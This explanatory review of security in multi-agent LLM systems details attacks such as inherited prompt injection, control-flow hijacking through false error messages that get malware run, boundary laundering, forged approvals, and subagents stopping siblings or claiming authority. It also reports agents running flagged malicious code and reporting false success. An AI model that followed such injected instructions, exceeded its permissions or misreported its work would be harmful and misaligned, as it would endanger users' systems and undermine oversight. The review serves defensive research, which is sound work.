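A subagent's copy of its parent's memory does not update when the parent's memory changes. Suppose a user asks an agent to email every customer about a product recall, and the agent gives the job to a subagent. A minute later, the user adds that customers in Canada should not get the email. The parent receives this correction, but the subagent continues with the old instruction.

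Security fixes can fail to reach subagents in the same way. If someone deletes an injected instruction from the parent's context, any subagent that already has a copy may still act on it. OpenClaw also let the model decide whether to save a new fact to a file or database or keep it only in the chat. If a correction stayed only in the chat, other agents might never see it.

Cai and colleagues treat this as the memory invariant extended over time. It differs from copying too much, because even a well-chosen selection can go out of date. The missing safeguard is a way to tell a running subagent that its information has changed.

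The test used a shared file containing the word "SAFE". The main agent read the file and recorded that it had verified the file as safe. Meanwhile, a subagent had changed the contents to "COMPROMISED", and neither agent learned what the other had done. If the file were large or hard to check again, other agents might rely on the false verification for a long time.

This failure is real, but programmers have long dealt with it in other software, where one program checks a file and another changes it before the first acts on the result. The test also concerns a shared file rather than inherited memory. Cai and colleagues did not report a test in which a subagent kept following an instruction after someone deleted it from the parent, which would be more worrying.

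### Stopping another agent's work

For the termination test, the main agent created two subagents that followed the price of Bitcoin. One reported every 30 minutes, and the other updated the price every ten seconds for an hour. The researchers told the reporting subagent to stop the updating one, and it did. This broke the termination invariant because the two subagents had the same parent and neither had authority over the other.

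Losing a price tracker is a small harm, and the user would probably notice. The harm would be more serious if a compromised subagent used the same power on another subagent that was checking its work or monitoring for attacks.

NVD's *CVE-2026-32915 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a closely related flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.11. A low-privilege subagent could stop or steer other subagents of the same parent. Steering is arguably worse, because a subagent with few tools could get one with more tools to do its work, as in the confused deputy problem. The security company VulnCheck rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

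Endor Labs, another security company, explains that this happened because OpenClaw checked a subagent's request against its parent's authority instead of its own, so the subagent could control everything its parent could, except itself. The fix removed the control tool from leaf subagents (those at the ends of the tree) by default and limited every agent to controlling its own descendants.

The fix makes the termination test harder to interpret, because Cai and colleagues tested "Version 3.13", apparently 2026.3.13, which should already have included it. The reporting subagent may not have counted as a leaf, or it may have stopped the other subagent by a different route, such as the command line. Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the agent's reasoning and not to a distinct tool call. But a model's output has no effect until a harness acts on it, so some call or command must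 have stopped the other subagent. Without knowing which one, a developer can't easily tell whether OpenClaw's fix would prevent the termination.

### Faults in the harness and faults in the model

Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from five more vendors to see whether the weaknesses depended on the model: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core behaviour. Cai and colleagues concluded that the faults are in the harness and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

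The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The paper doesn't report how many times each test was run or how often it succeeded, so one model could have complied every time and another once in ten attempts. The five models might also share the weakness of readily following any instruction in their context.

The harness copied the parent's conversation, gave the subagent its tools and failed to check who could stop whom, and it would do the same with a different model. But the model chose to act on the popcorn rule, run the disguised program and stop the other subagent. A more cautious model could lower the chance of harm, even though the harness would still permit it.

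OpenClaw's repair history is better evidence that harnesses have faults of their own, because programmers fixed OpenClaw's faults by changing its code. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44998*, OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20 could add certain bundled tools after applying the rules that restricted tools, so a subagent could end up with a tool that its user had forbidden. *CVE-2026-35662* (2026), from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a missing check that let leaf subagents in versions before 2026.3.22 send messages to sessions outside their authority.

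Subagents can also inherit too few of their parent's restrictions. OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) describes restricted subagents that could create new sessions without passing on their restrictions, such as limits on how many agents they could create and which ones they could control. A restricted agent could escape its limits by handing work to a child that didn't have them. A harness therefore has to pass on every restriction, even when it passes on very little memory.

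Cai and colleagues also looked at two other open-source harnesses, Hermes and Agent Zero, which create only task-oriented subagents. Neither copies the parent's full conversation, and the termination attack doesn't apply because only session-based subagents can carry it out. Subagents in both can still work from outdated information, and neither harness matches tools to roles. Hermes does prompt the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mostly to missing features, so the same problems could appear if the developers add those features.

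### Three proposed defences

Their first proposal is a capability registry. When a parent creates a subagent, it registers the tools and powers the subagent's role requires. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a parent can't grant a permission it doesn't have. The harness checks each action against the registry before carrying it out. In the Bitcoin example, the reporting subagent's entry would not include the power to stop its neighbour.

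Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that no subagent can exceed its registered permissions. This follows from the design if every action goes through the check, but the permissions themselves may be too broad. A subagent that runs software tests usually needs the command line, which may let it change files or stop other programs. A compromised parent could also give its subagent a more powerful role than necessary, up to the limit of the parent's own permissions.

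One proposed way to limit inherited memory is to divide the parent's memory into segments and label each by sensitivity, for example as public, task-specific, or privileged. A subagent would receive only the segments its role is cleared to see. The popcorn rule would be labelled as specific to the main agent's task, so the joke-telling subagent would not receive it.

They leave the labelling to future work, and it may be the hardest part. Sensitivity labels are also better suited to protecting passwords and private messages than to stopping many injections. Text from a public web page isn't secret, so a sensible system would label it public and let every subagent read it, including any instruction an attacker had hidden there. A label recording where the text came from would help more against injection.

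For outdated memory, Cai and colleagues propose a shared, permanent log of changes. Before acting on information, a subagent would check the log to see whether anyone had withdrawn it since the subagent received it. The log would also record updates to shared files, so the main agent in the "SAFE" test would have had to check the file again. A model might ignore an entry in the log, so they also suggest a stronger version in which the harness rejects work based on outdated information. The log can't identify malicious text, so someone still has to notice an injection before withdrawing it.

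Cai and colleagues report no runs with any of these defences in place. Instead, they explain why the relevant defence would have blocked each attack. They also did not measure how many legitimate tasks would fail under the restrictions.

### The cost of too little context

A subagent with a clean context starts with only the information its parent includes. Anthropic's guide *Subagents in the SDK* tells developers to put any file paths, error messages and decisions that a subagent needs into its prompt. The guide is for users of the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents on top of Claude Code.

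Suppose a user tells the main agent to tidy up a program but leave the payments folder alone because another team is working on it. Twenty messages later, the main agent asks a subagent to "remove unused code" without mentioning the folder. If the subagent had received a full copy of the conversation, it would have had the warning. Vague assignments in Anthropic's research system led to similar mistakes without any attacker.

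Which risk matters more depends on the task. Suppose parents leave out an important instruction in 5% of tasks, and 1% of conversations contain an injection that a subagent with a full copy would follow. If a full copy would prevent every omission and a clean context would block every injection, the clean context causes less harm overall only if following an injection is more than five times as harmful as missing an instruction. That may well be true for a subagent that can make payments, but it is less likely for one that can only read the company's own files.

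OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* similarly recommends a clean context for fresh research or any work that the parent can explain in the task description. It recommends copying the conversation when the work depends on earlier results or detailed instructions.

### What two harnesses pass on by default

According to their current documentation, OpenClaw and the Claude Agent SDK usually start subagents with a clean context but give them many of the parent's tools. Both use "fork" for a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's conversation.

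| | Claude Agent SDK | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's conversation | Only in a fork | Only in a fork, which is the default for subagents tied to a chat thread |
| Instruction files | The project's notes file, unless the developer excludes it | Startup files from the workspace of the agent that does the work |
| Tools, if nobody sets a limit | Every tool available to subagents | Those allowed to the parent or target agent, minus a fixed list |
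| Creating more subagents | Yes, down to a depth limit | Yes, above depth 5 in the tree |

The exception for chat threads may help explain the popcorn result. Cai and colleagues used a Discord server and session-based subagents, and OpenClaw now copies the conversation by default when a subagent is tied to a thread. If the version they tested did the same, the copying was a deliberate feature, though a poor default for a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes.

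In the Claude Agent SDK, a subagent gets every tool available to subagents unless the developer specifies a list. Subagents run in the background by default. There, according to Anthropic, they can read and change files, run commands, fetch web pages, and use every tool from outside services that the main agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They lose a few tools, such as the one for asking the user a question. Rules that forbid particular commands also apply to subagents, which limits how they can use the tools they have.

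Developers can replace this default with a short list of allowed tools. Anthropic gives the example of a code reviewer that can only read and search files. The subagent has no access to tools left off the list, so it can't use them even if it tries to follow an injected instruction. Developers need to be particularly careful about allowing the command line, because a subagent can usually change files with it even without the tools for writing and editing them. One of Anthropic's examples removes those tools but keeps the command line.

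OpenClaw starts a subagent with the tools allowed to the parent or target agent. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, it then removes tools for tasks such as system control, scheduling and sending messages to other sessions. It doesn't remove the command line, so a subagent can keep that if the starting policy allows it. Users can restrict the tools further. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about subagents that run in a session the user can see. According to the policy page, the fixed removals apply to them, except for one messaging tool, but according to the OpenClaw overview, they don't, so anyone relying on those removals would have to test them.

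Forks lose much of the protection of a clean context. In the Claude Agent SDK, a fork receives the parent's conversation and all of its tools, including those usually removed for subagents. Since version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, Claude can start a fork on its own initiative unless the developer has forbidden it. An agent in OpenClaw can also request a fork, and OpenClaw warns that some forks receive earlier tool results with passwords and other secrets unmasked. If the parent's conversation is too long to copy, OpenClaw starts the subagent with a clean context and adds a note explaining why. A parent that relied on the copy to pass on a warning then has to notice the note and send the warning itself.

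## How a web page can reach the agent that runs code

Restricting a subagent's tools limits what that subagent can do, but the subagent still reports to an orchestrator that may direct more powerful agents. For example, a hostile page can't make a subagent run a program if the subagent can only open web pages, but the page can affect the subagent's report. The orchestrator uses that report to decide what to do next, which may include giving a task to an agent that runs code. The code-running agent then acts as a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf.

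### One run from start to finish

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes which agent acts next. In a typical run, a user asks for the contents of a web page, and the orchestrator gives the job to a browsing agent. The page contains a false error message that makes running a certain program seem necessary for getting the content. The browsing agent can't run programs, so it reports the error to the orchestrator. To finish the task, the orchestrator follows the report and asks the code-running agent to run the program, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

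Each agent did roughly what its developers wanted. The browsing agent reported what it found, the orchestrator looked for a way around an obstacle, and the code-running agent followed the orchestrator's instruction. Triedman and colleagues distinguish between data, such as the article the user wanted, and metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator has to act on metadata to recover from a broken link or a missing file. The attack disguises the attacker's instruction as metadata.

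The browsing agent can sometimes pass work to the code-running agent without the orchestrator deciding to. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates attacks on agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. In the simplest one, the browsing agent reads a hostile page and hands the work directly to the code-running agent. In another, the first page plants a false user preference in the browsing agent's memory, and the attack begins only when the user later asks for a different page.

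Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these routes exist but not how reliably they work. Attacks that work through memory are especially hard to assess. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers covered attacks that develop across several sessions.

### Success rates in 2025

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They used three of AutoGen's orchestrators. Magentic-One keeps a written record of the task's progress, Selector chooses the next agent without such a record, and Round Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models didn't work in Crew AI.

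The researchers combined two wordings of the user's request with three false error messages and ran each version ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of orchestrator and model. The margin of error is up to about 13 percentage points either way. They altered the code-running agent to record any attempt to run the attacker's program instead of running it. The table gives the success rates for their main attack, in which a web page led the system to download a file and run it.

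| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports that the attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time overall, depending on the orchestrator. But simple averages of the rates in the table are 49% to 77%, so the individual rates are safer to use than the averages.

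The success rates also depended heavily on how the attack arrived. In AutoGen, they fell to 19–22% when one page held both the false error and the program. In MetaGPT, attacks from a local file succeeded only 3% of the time, so a developer who tested only that version would have thought MetaGPT nearly safe.

The researchers also asked the systems directly to run such a program, to see whether they would have done so anyway. With GPT-4o, the systems never complied, and they refused outright in 72% of runs. With GPT-4o-mini, they complied in 6% of runs. With the Gemini models, they never refused, and they complied in 41% of runs with Flash and 37% with Pro. The indirect route therefore made a large difference for the OpenAI models, but the Gemini models often ran malicious code even when asked directly. Three older prompt-injection templates almost never worked.

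This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using multiple agents. The direct requests went to the same multi-agent systems, and the study had no single agent that could both browse and run code. The older templates were also a weak baseline, since the researchers had designed the false errors for these systems. The researchers argue that hijacking is a different kind of attack from prompt injection. Trail of Bits calls it a variant of prompt injection, which seems more accurate, because in both cases an agent treats an outsider's text as a reason to act.

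### Why a relayed request gets through

An agent may refuse a stranger's request and then carry out the same request when another agent relays it, partly because of where the request appears in its context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Developers train models to give a user's instructions more weight than text from a web page, which helps protect the browsing agent when it reads an attacker's text. But once the orchestrator has written that text into a task, the code-running agent receives it as an instruction, and the same training makes it more likely to obey.

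The code-running agent also has less information because it never sees the web page. Running a file to find out what it produces is an ordinary request in programming, so the agent would have to ask where the file came from to recognise the attack.

One agent's refusal may not stop the others. In one of the AutoGen runs, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote it, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. These are anecdotes, but they resemble the consultancy experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of agents carried on after one member objected.

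*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that all 18 of the models it tested would install and run malware when a peer agent asked. That is only one more than the 17 compromised by a direct malicious instruction. An instruction hidden in a document the models retrieved compromised 15.

Messages between agents aren't always the most effective channel for injections. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 31% for injections through these messages, compared with 44% for one attack hidden in an external service's response. The main advantage of going through the orchestrator may be access, since it can write to the code-running agent and an outsider usually can't.

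### Would better-trained models solve the problem?

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and newer ones resist injection much better. OpenAI lists using GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini among its safety measures for agents because these models follow the developer's instructions better and are more resistant to injected ones.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view in multi-agent systems. It adapts AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection, into MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. In the office tasks, for example, separate subagents handle email, the calendar and files. The paper reports 949 attacks on each model, and the table shows the results without any added defence.

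| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-5.5 completed somewhat more of the harmless tasks than GPT-4.1, but the attacks that worked on GPT-4.1 more than a third of the time never worked on GPT-5.5. A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is resistant. Flash Lite completed so few harmless tasks that it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, and this caution would stop some attacks too.

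Tests of current coding agents also found large improvements, although these tests didn't involve teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios repeated ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% without it. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so no model in the comparison faced attacks designed specifically for it.

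Attackers who adapt succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding, depending on the model. The participants could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers can't. But even at 0.5%, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, weeks after Anthropic published its result of zero, the researcher Rehberger got past Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five runs.

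An agent that resists injected commands may still believe a subagent's false report. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious subagent could persuade an orchestrator to involve it in tasks outside its job. For example, a delivery agent might claim that its role has expanded and that payments should now go through it. After one such claim, made without evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol involved the subagent in 83% of later tasks that were outside the subagent's job. The rate was 16% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the subagent forged records of having handled such tasks before, the rate rose to 99% for Gemini and 53% for DeepSeek.

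This experiment measured unauthorised participation, and no agent ran malicious code. It also assumed that the attacker fully controlled a subagent, which is more than a hostile web page usually achieves. But the orchestrator let a subagent's report determine who should do the work, and control-flow hijacking depends on the same mistake. An explicit warning not to accept claims of authority reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 83% to 26% for bare claims, but had little effect when the subagent pretended that its task was still going on. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and it made Qwen3.8-Flash more vulnerable to that pretence.

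A more capable orchestrator can make an attack more likely to succeed. In the 2025 experiments, one attack on Crew AI required the system to take several steps to collect a user's personal data and send it away. The attack succeeded in 18% to 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, and in 3% to 42% with GPT-4o-mini. Triedman and colleagues think this is because a stronger orchestrator carries out long tasks more reliably.

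Better training has made the simpler attacks much rarer, but it hasn't given orchestrators a reliable way to tell whether a plausible report is true. Developers therefore still have reason to add defences outside the model.

### Fixed fields between agents

OpenAI recommends that agents pass each other structured outputs, which have fixed fields, instead of free text. *AgentSys* (2026) applies structured outputs to a tree of agents. A worker agent reads the raw web page or file, whose text the main agent never receives, and returns a short result in a format chosen in advance. Ordinary code checks the format, and the subtask fails if the result doesn't fit.

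To stop a false error message, developers would have to restrict status reports in the same way. A browsing agent that could choose only between "found", "not found" and "login required" could report a failure to the orchestrator, but it couldn't pass on the attacker's suggestion for fixing it. Trail of Bits recommends similar limits on memory. A weather agent that needs to remember a user's preferred units should be able to store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius".

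Fixed fields are much less useful when the user wants a summary, because a summary needs free text, which can contain an instruction. They also don't stop a hostile page from supplying a false price in the correct format, or from leading the browsing agent to choose "login required" when the orchestrator would respond by sending a password. OpenAI and Trail of Bits recommend these limits without measuring how many attacks they stop, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about how they work.

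### Isolating the agent that reads untrusted text

The evidence for isolation is better. CaMeL, a 2025 design for protecting a single agent, divides the work between two models. One writes a short program to carry out the user's request, without seeing any web pages or files. The other reads that untrusted text but has no tools. An injected instruction can change a value the program uses, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

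Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting every agent this way doesn't protect the team. In their demonstration, which ran on GPT-5.2, a user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained an injected instruction. The instruction never reached the planning model of the database agent or the orchestrator, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into a request to a messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the entire request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

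They call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. They prove that every tree of two or more agents has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that for any two tools an agent has, some user request will make the agent put the result of the first into its call to the second. If the first tool returns untrusted text and the second is another agent, that text becomes part of the second agent's instructions. The proof shows that a vulnerable request exists, but not that such requests are common.

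Attacks rarely succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately. On MultiAgentDojo, they succeeded 0.5% of the time with GPT-4.1, 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and never with the other three models. All of the successful attacks involved boundary laundering.

To close the gap, the researchers built multi-CaMeL, which splits each request between agents into an instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and the content itself, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The harness tracks where each value came from and keeps anything a tool returned out of the instruction. No attack succeeded against this version, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each model. Most of the benefit came from protecting the individual agents, since multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine further attacks out of 4,745.

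Isolation also made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any results, so it couldn't add a step when something unexpected came up. Isolation protects against control-flow hijacking largely by removing this ability to improvise, which the attack exploits.

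For GPT-5.5, isolation had a measurable drawback and no measurable benefit, because none of the attacks had worked without it. A developer might reasonably decide against isolation based on these results, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero success rate may reflect the attacks in their benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. In their own system, untrusted data can still determine which of several planned steps an agent takes, and the tracking code can miss some indirect effects of that data. The design also covers only parents and their subagents, so it doesn't yet protect messages between peers.

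### Confirmation before execution

A system can also stop an attack at the last step by asking for confirmation before it runs any code. OpenAI tells developers to keep approvals on for every operation with outside tools, including reading. But people approve nearly everything. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission requests in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

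Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the gap between the testers and the automatic check is large enough to treat human approval as a weak safeguard when requests are frequent.

People reviewing requests would find the attack described here even harder to spot if they saw only a command to run a file, and not the web page that led to it. Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of sources to each input as it passes between agents. Ordinary code could then block forbidden routes, such as one from a web page to the code-running agent, before anyone was asked to approve the request.

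Claude Code's auto mode checks handoffs between agents as well as individual actions. When an orchestrator delegates a task, a classifier can block the handoff if the user doesn't seem to have wanted the task done. The classifier also reviews the subagent's work afterward, but then it can only attach a warning to the report. The orchestrator still receives the report and has to decide what to do about the warning.

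If the orchestrator tries to run a dangerous command, the classifier can still block it. It receives the user's messages and the agents' tool calls, but not the web pages the agents read or their reasons for their actions, so an attacker has less opportunity to influence it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because the classifier treated something the user had said as permission.

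A check like this is most useful alongside other defences. If 5% of hostile pages led an orchestrator to request a dangerous command, and the classifier missed 17% of those commands, fewer than 1% of the pages would succeed. This assumes the two failures are independent, but an attack that looks like a natural part of the user's task could get past both the orchestrator and the classifier for the same reason.

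## A forged approval in a four-agent pipeline

Developers can also protect a team of agents by checking each action just before it takes effect. An attacker may have fooled several agents by then, so the check can't rely on the agents' judgments. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested such a check in a chain of four agents that could change a store of emails.

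A Supervisor sends each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor, in that order. The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them, and the Validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task. The Executor carries out approved tasks and is the only one of the four that can change the email store. All four communicate through one shared record. Only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, so the Supervisor and the Executor are ordinary programs and not agents in the usual sense.

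The Executor can make two checks before it acts. The first is for a token, a piece of data that is computed with a secret key and shows the approval is genuine. Each token is valid for one task and can be used only once. The second compares the requested action with a written policy that lists the actions allowed on each kind of data. Ordinary code runs both checks, and the policy check ignores anything the agents have said about the task.

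The store contained the headers of 1,000 emails from Enron, whose internal messages are a common research dataset. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each task three times per condition on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

### Two attacks

In the first attack, called memory poisoning, a compromised Validator puts forged approvals into the shared record. The researchers replaced the Validator's model with a short program that approved every task, so the test assumes the attacker already controls the Validator and doesn't show how an attacker would gain that control.

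In the second attack, the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely states that someone has already approved the task, and gives a confidence score and a claimed source for the approval. The Validator is still a working model, but it receives only the Researcher's summary, which doesn't show that the approval came from a document.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks the Validator approved | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
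| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the checks off, the compromised Validator got every unsafe task carried out, as expected, since nothing else could stop it. With the checks on, the Executor refused all the unsafe tasks and still completed all the safe ones.

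The forged approval never led to an unsafe action, even with the checks off. The Validator treated it as suspicious and rejected all the unsafe tasks, along with about half of the legitimate ones. The forgery would therefore have worked quite well for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work. Safin and colleagues attribute the fall from 59.3% to 49.1% to variation in the Validator's judgement. The checks don't explain it, because they can only block tasks that the Validator has approved.

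They also acknowledge that this forgery was conspicuous. A more plausible one might fool the Validator, so the result is weak evidence that models resist forged approvals in general.

### The Judgment Bypass Rate

Safin and colleagues introduced the Judgment Bypass Rate (JBR) to distinguish a fooled agent from a harmful action. It is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the Validator's review was skipped or gave way to the forged approval:

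JBR = bypassed reviews / unsafe tasks under attack

The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor actually carries out.

Suppose an attacker plants forged approvals in the documents for 20 unsafe tasks, one of which is to delete every email from the legal department. The Validator accepts 8 of the forgeries, including the one for the deletion, so the JBR is 8/20, or 40%. The policy lets the chain read and label emails but not delete them, so the Executor refuses the deletion. It refuses six of the other seven approved tasks but carries out one because of a mistake in the policy, so the Unsafe Action Rate is 1/20, or 5%.

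Eight attacks got past the Validator, and the policy stopped seven of them. A few more mistakes in the policy could let those seven through as well. A developer who measured only harmful actions would see the 5% and might wrongly conclude that the Validator was working well.

In the memory-poisoning test, the JBR was 100% by construction, because the researchers had removed the model whose judgement it measures.

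### Which check stopped the attack

To find out which check mattered, the researchers turned the token and policy checks on and off separately. They gave the attacker the secret key and ran each of the four combinations once on all 60 tasks. The policy check alone did as well as both checks together, while the token check alone stopped nothing.

The token fails because the attacker is assumed to have the key and can therefore make valid tokens. A token should still stop an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues leave that test to future work. It presumably wouldn't help if a document persuaded an honest Validator to approve an unsafe task, because the token would be genuine. A separate rule has to determine whether an action is allowed, since a signature can show only who approved it.

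The policy's perfect record is weak evidence about how hard it is to write a good policy. In the main tests, the researchers derived the policy from the same labels they used to grade the results, so it was bound to match them. They then wrote a second policy by hand without using the labels, and it also stopped every unsafe action. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote the tasks and the policy, which had to cover only 13 kinds of action. The rules that Cai and colleagues proposed for OpenClaw also depend on someone writing a correct policy.

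### Removing the forged approval

The Executor's checks can't reverse the Validator's rejection of a legitimate task. To reduce these rejections, the researchers added an Observer, an extra call to the same model between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer removes claims that someone has already approved the task or that further review is unnecessary, and keeps the rest of the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% (53 of 108 runs) to 7.4% (8 of 108).

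With the suspicious claim gone, the Validator also approved unsafe tasks in three of 72 runs (4.2%), compared with none before. The policy check blocked all three. In a chain without that check, the Observer would have saved 45 legitimate tasks but let three unsafe actions through, which might be a bad trade if those actions were serious.

The forgeries were easy for the Observer to detect because they all contained the same explicit kind of claim. In a separate test, it distinguished 60 clean summaries from 60 tampered ones without error. An attacker who reworded the claim to avoid detection would probably succeed more often.

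The test used four agents in one framework, with one model and a fixed order of work, so it can't show how well these defences would transfer to other teams of agents. None of the agents chose which other agent to consult, created a subagent or wrote its own commands. A coding agent can take far more than 13 kinds of action, so its policy would be much harder to write.

### How much a subagent's name matters

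In many harnesses, the orchestrator decides which subagent to believe, and it may know only a name and short description of each. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that an orchestrator may trust a subagent's report more than a raw tool result because the report comes from its own side.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how a subagent's displayed identity affects the authority it gets. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 30 scenarios with 63 versions each, or 1,890 tasks in total. The scenarios include poisoned web pages, malicious add-ons and corrupted memory files. In each task, an orchestrator works with four subagents. One is privately instructed to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek control of the work, while the other three act for the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must authorise a subagent to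 make each change.

The subagents' labels are hidden, true or swapped. A label can give the subagent's model name, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers tested eight orchestrators, a stronger and a cheaper model from each of the GPT, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families. All eight ran in the OpenCode harness, and some also ran in OpenClaw or Pi. These pairings of orchestrator and harness made 16 systems, which produced 27,826 valid runs. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96.

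The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on what the team then did, raising the share of tasks in which the risky response determined the action from 18.1% to 25.3%. When the displayed model names were swapped, the risky subagent received some of the work in 79.1% of tasks, up from 64.2%.

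These differences may not come entirely from the labels. In the examples Mao and colleagues give, the models behind the subagents change along with the label, and in two of the three, the risky subagent's position in the list also changes. An orchestrator that usually calls the first subagent listed could therefore produce a difference whatever the labels were. A cleaner test would change only the label.

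When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response 72.0% of the time on average, with rates for individual systems ranging from 48% to 100%. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs, less than 3% of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. More often, nothing contradicted any of the responses. This happened in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

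Acting on the risky response did not always lead to harm. In OpenCode, Kimi-K3 acted on it in 92% of the contradicted cases but had the lowest score for harm at the end of the task, 12.6 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on it in 48.6% and had a harm score of 20.5. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score can conceal poor decisions about whom to trust. But their measure of acting on the risky response may include cases in which the orchestrator used a harmless part of it.

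When all four subagents had reported, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases if the orchestrator changed course before the first action and 56.5% if it did so after it. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The researchers also tried three defences with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the labels, supplying proof that the labels were genuine, and requiring a check before any change to the files. The table gives the harm score at the end of the task. Higher scores are worse.

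| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
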